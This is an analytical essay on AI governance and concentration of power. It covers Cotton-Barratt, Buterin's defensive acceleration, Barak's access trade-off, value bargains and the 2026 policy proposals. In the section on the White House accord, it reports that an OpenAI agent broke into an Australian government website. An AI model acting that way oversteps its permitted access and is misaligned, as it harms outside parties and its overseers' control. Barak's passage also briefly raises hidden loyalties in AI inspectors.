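The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts whoever uses it. He argues that something is wrong with a project that gathers enough power to take over the world, even if it uses that power kindly, because everyone else would live at its mercy, as a slave does under a benevolent master. But a group may legitimately try to persuade others to share its values, or earn money and spend it on what it cares about.

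Cotton-Barratt also argues that power corrupts because people behave fairly well towards each other partly as a result of having similar amounts of power and depending on one another. A project that did not depend on anyone would escape this pressure to behave well, and it would attract people who wanted power for its own sake. An international coalition would be better than one company or country, but it would still need the consent of ordinary citizens, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing very quickly.

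If he is right that living at someone's mercy is bad in itself, the earlier calculations overvalued a good ruler. If correcting for this lowers a good ruler's value from 100 to 85, with a bad ruler still at −100 and no ruler at 60, the break-even probability that the ruler is good rises from 0.80 to 160/185, or about 0.86.

However, people in an uncoordinated world are also at the mercy of others, including anyone who can release a deadly virus. If that lowers the value of having no ruler by the same 15 points, the break-even probability falls to 145/185, or about 0.78. The argument favours having no ruler only if being at the mercy of one ruler is worse than being at the mercy of many dangerous people.

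Cotton-Barratt says he is deliberately giving one side of the case, and that a single project might be inevitable or even the best option available. He would trust people more to run one if they had looked seriously for alternatives and admitted its flaws. That is sensible, though an ambitious leader could easily learn to make the same admissions. Having three projects would ease his worry, unless they colluded.

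### Defences that everyone can use

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to reduce the need for a powerful enforcer. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over those people. Examples include better vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws. Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

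Herd objects that this works only if defence wins in every domain. The objection is strong for attacks that could end civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic, but weaker for attacks that people can survive and learn from, because defenders don't have to stop all of those.

Even there, imperfect defences can still be useful. Suppose that early detection, air filters and rapid vaccines each independently stop 80% of engineered pandemics. Only 0.8% would get past all three. If terrorists made 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 55%. But if restrictions on dangerous AI advice cut the attempts to 10, the chance would be about 8%. Defences make modest restrictions much more effective, so people might not need the constant surveillance that Bostrom imagined.

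Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested fitting industrial AI chips with a device that stops them unless three international bodies all approve their continued use every week. Because the approval would apply to every chip or to none, the bodies could halt AI but couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. This would make them unusually safe enforcers. However, a state able to make its own chips could leave the device out.

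### Access and misuse

Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a trade-off between control and distribution. Restricting the best AI to governments and a few trusted companies makes it harder for terrorists to get, but gives those few a great advantage over everyone else. Giving everyone access prevents any small group from having that advantage, but terrorists get the AI too.

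A toy calculation shows why neither extreme is safe. Suppose each holder of a powerful AI has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, and the chance that one of them seizes power is 20% divided by the number of holders.

| Number of holders | Chance of catastrophic misuse | Chance that one holder seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
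| 1,000 | 63% | 0.02% |

The combined risk is lowest with about 14 holders. If better defences reduced each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.01%, the lowest-risk number would rise to about 45. On these invented figures, defensive technology makes it safer to spread power more widely.

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, describes how a panic over AI misuse could lead to an extreme concentration of power and contribute to a war. In his scenario, terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government tries to prevent further misuse by keeping all new models from the public. This leaves only the companies and the security services with the best AI. China stops releasing its models and begins a secret project of its own. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

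A pause in AI development could also entrench the leading companies, as the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons entrenched the countries that already had them. Inspectors might need very intrusive powers to detect cheating, because developers could disguise training a new model as ordinary use of an old one. Barak still wants researchers to work on verification, and considers a verified pause a real option.

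He doesn't want to rely on AI systems refusing to help a tyrant, because an AI in a secret military facility may know too little to recognise a coup, and because he thinks elected governments, not companies, should decide when an AI may disobey. He would rather give legislatures, courts and journalists powerful AI of their own. An AI inspector could read huge numbers of secret documents, report any wrongdoing and then have its memory erased. But a company that supplied both the government's AI and the inspectors could hide the same loyalty in all of them, so overseers would be safer with systems from several developers.

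Barak also hopes that monitoring will let companies offer powerful models to the public, since a North Korean spy who expects an American company to detect a plot may not dare to try it. This works only for models that run on the company's computers, because nobody can monitor an open-weight model that the spy has downloaded. Barak works for OpenAI, which sells access to its models, so his preferred solution also benefits his employer, though that doesn't make it wrong.

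### Bargains between different values

Even if common rules prevented every disaster, people would still disagree about what to do with the future. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that any amount of reflection will lead everyone to accept the best moral view and act on it. They put more hope in bargains between people who want different things.

Suppose two groups each control half of the Earth and half of the distant galaxies. The first cares mainly about preserving nature on Earth, so it values the Earth at 90 and the galaxies at 10. The second wants to fill the galaxies with happy people, so it values the galaxies at 90 and the Earth at 10. If they don't trade, each group's share is worth 50 to it. If the first group trades its half of the galaxies for the rest of the Earth, each group's share is worth 90 to it. A ruler from either group could take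 everything, which would be worth 100 to that group and leave the other with nothing.

When power is divided among several actors, they can trade because each has something the others want. It is also more likely that at least one of them cares about a value that most people overlook. If each of ten actors had an independent 10% chance of holding that value, the chance that at least one did would be about 65%, compared with 10% for a single ruler.

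Trade helps less when people want the same thing for incompatible purposes. If both groups cared only about the galaxies, each would have to settle for half. Powerless people, animals and future generations would have nothing to offer, so they would depend on others to bargain for them. They might fare better under a good ruler than under a bargain among the powerful.

The groups also need to trust that the bargain will hold. If the first group hands over its galaxies now in return for a promise to leave the Earth alone forever, the second may have little reason to keep that promise a thousand years later. AI systems that both sides had inspected might enforce it, if neither side could secretly alter them.

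Threats are a greater danger. The second group could demand all the galaxies by threatening to burn the Earth's forests. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. In the example, trade raises each group's outcome from 50 to 90. If letting the groups deal with each other also created a chance of extreme suffering, valued at −10,000, trade would be worthwhile only if that chance were below about 0.4%.

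A rule against threats would have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. One test is whether an action would leave the other side worse off than if the two had never met. Under this test, a power may refuse to sell a galaxy but may not threaten to burn a forest. Several powers could agree to punish anyone who broke the rule, but the punishment would itself be a threat, so they would need to limit it to restoring what the victim had lost.

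### What the proposals of 2026 would centralise

In 2026, politicians and companies proposed several ways to govern AI. None would create a world ruler, but they differ in how much they would centralise control.

| Proposal | What it would centralise | What it would leave dispersed | Who could defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing law | The power to block American models | Research, ownership and profits | Foreign developers, and American ones that mislead the inspectors |
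| Sacks's alternative | Nothing | Each company's choice of speed | Any company that prefers to race |
| The open-weights letter | Nothing | Models that anyone can download | Any user who removes the safeguards |
| The White House accord | Nothing beyond each company | Testing, auditing and enforcement | Every signatory, and everyone who didn't sign |
| The Manchester Compact | Standards | Laws and enforcement | Any government |

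Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines an American law, though Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

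Under this law, the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That would close a gap in present policy, since the public has never seen the most powerful models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

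China does not have to wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each new generation of models were delayed by two to three months in America but not in China, that lead would disappear after two to six generations. It would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because the delays would then slow them too. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the lead.

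American companies could defect more quietly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan but doubts that its enforcement would be strong enough. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators all the promised access.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thinks the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In August, he compared a similar plan to the queues at American driving-licence offices and predicted "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). He replied to Amodei's September essay that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier and need nobody's permission (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called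 Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

Regulatory capture is a real danger. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years without approving a new major carrier. It also objects that the likely evaluators share donors with Anthropic. But a framework that Anthropic published in June would exempt most small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework applies only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such rules would mostly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals, though they might discourage a smaller company from growing past the threshold.

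Sacks's alternative is weak because, as Coxon described, the companies don't trust each other. Each would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had. A formal pact could expose them to antitrust risks, which *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to limit. Sacks is right that companies alarmed by their own models can act today, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But voluntary action doesn't restrain a company that isn't alarmed.

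A regulator with the power to stop AI could become a danger. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Sacks fears that such officials would use approval of new models to build a state of surveillance and censorship, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). A bill that senators from both parties were negotiating before the November elections would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. This applies Deudney's principle on a small scale, because a second power, the court, could overrule the regulator. It would work better if the judges had technical advisers independent of both the regulator and the companies.

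WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes another bill, the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". No such law is likely to pass soon without Trump's consent. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, explains that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats won about 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes.

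Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, worries more about concentrated power. According to News Anyway, he described the choice on a podcast as between "AI authoritarianism" and liberty, and said it would be very bad if one company or government controlled AI. He claimed that trading liberty for safety has always been a net loss in the long run. That is too sweeping, since laws that stop private citizens from owning nuclear weapons make that trade and few people regret them.

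Soon after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, 32 organisations signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Open-weight models help people who would otherwise depend on a few companies, but OpenAI keeps its own best models closed. The policy requested in the letter would therefore spread slightly weaker AI widely while leaving the strongest AI, and most of the chips, with those who already have them.

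On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes four layers of checks. Each company must monitor its own models, appoint a team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no standard testing method.

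Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese company is a party to the accord. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its commitments. OpenAI, for example, learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, but did not tell the government until 10 September.

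The accord is closer to Kant's league than to Deudney's union, but it lacks the check Kant relied on, since the people a disaster would harm have no vote in these companies. It could still be useful if the auditors published their findings, because customers and voters might then punish a company that the accord has no power to punish. Trump has suggested a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but hasn't said what powers it would have.

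Britain's Manchester Compact is the only one of these proposals designed to include both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies, to which both countries belong, to agree that people must always be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would have to report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep bad actors from getting AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

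Burnham's model for the compact is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports. In that response, small working groups drew up principles for each country to put into effect. The compact would leave enforcement to national governments, so it would not create a new ruler, but a government could sign it and then fail to inspect its own companies. In a banking crisis, each country wants its own banks to survive, but a government that hoped to win the AI race might not want its own companies to slow down.

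Common standards would still make it easier for governments to notice cheating and for companies to show that they weren't cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, plans to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The leaders are not due to sign anything until their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait that long. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it will be about ten times what it is today by the Manchester summit.
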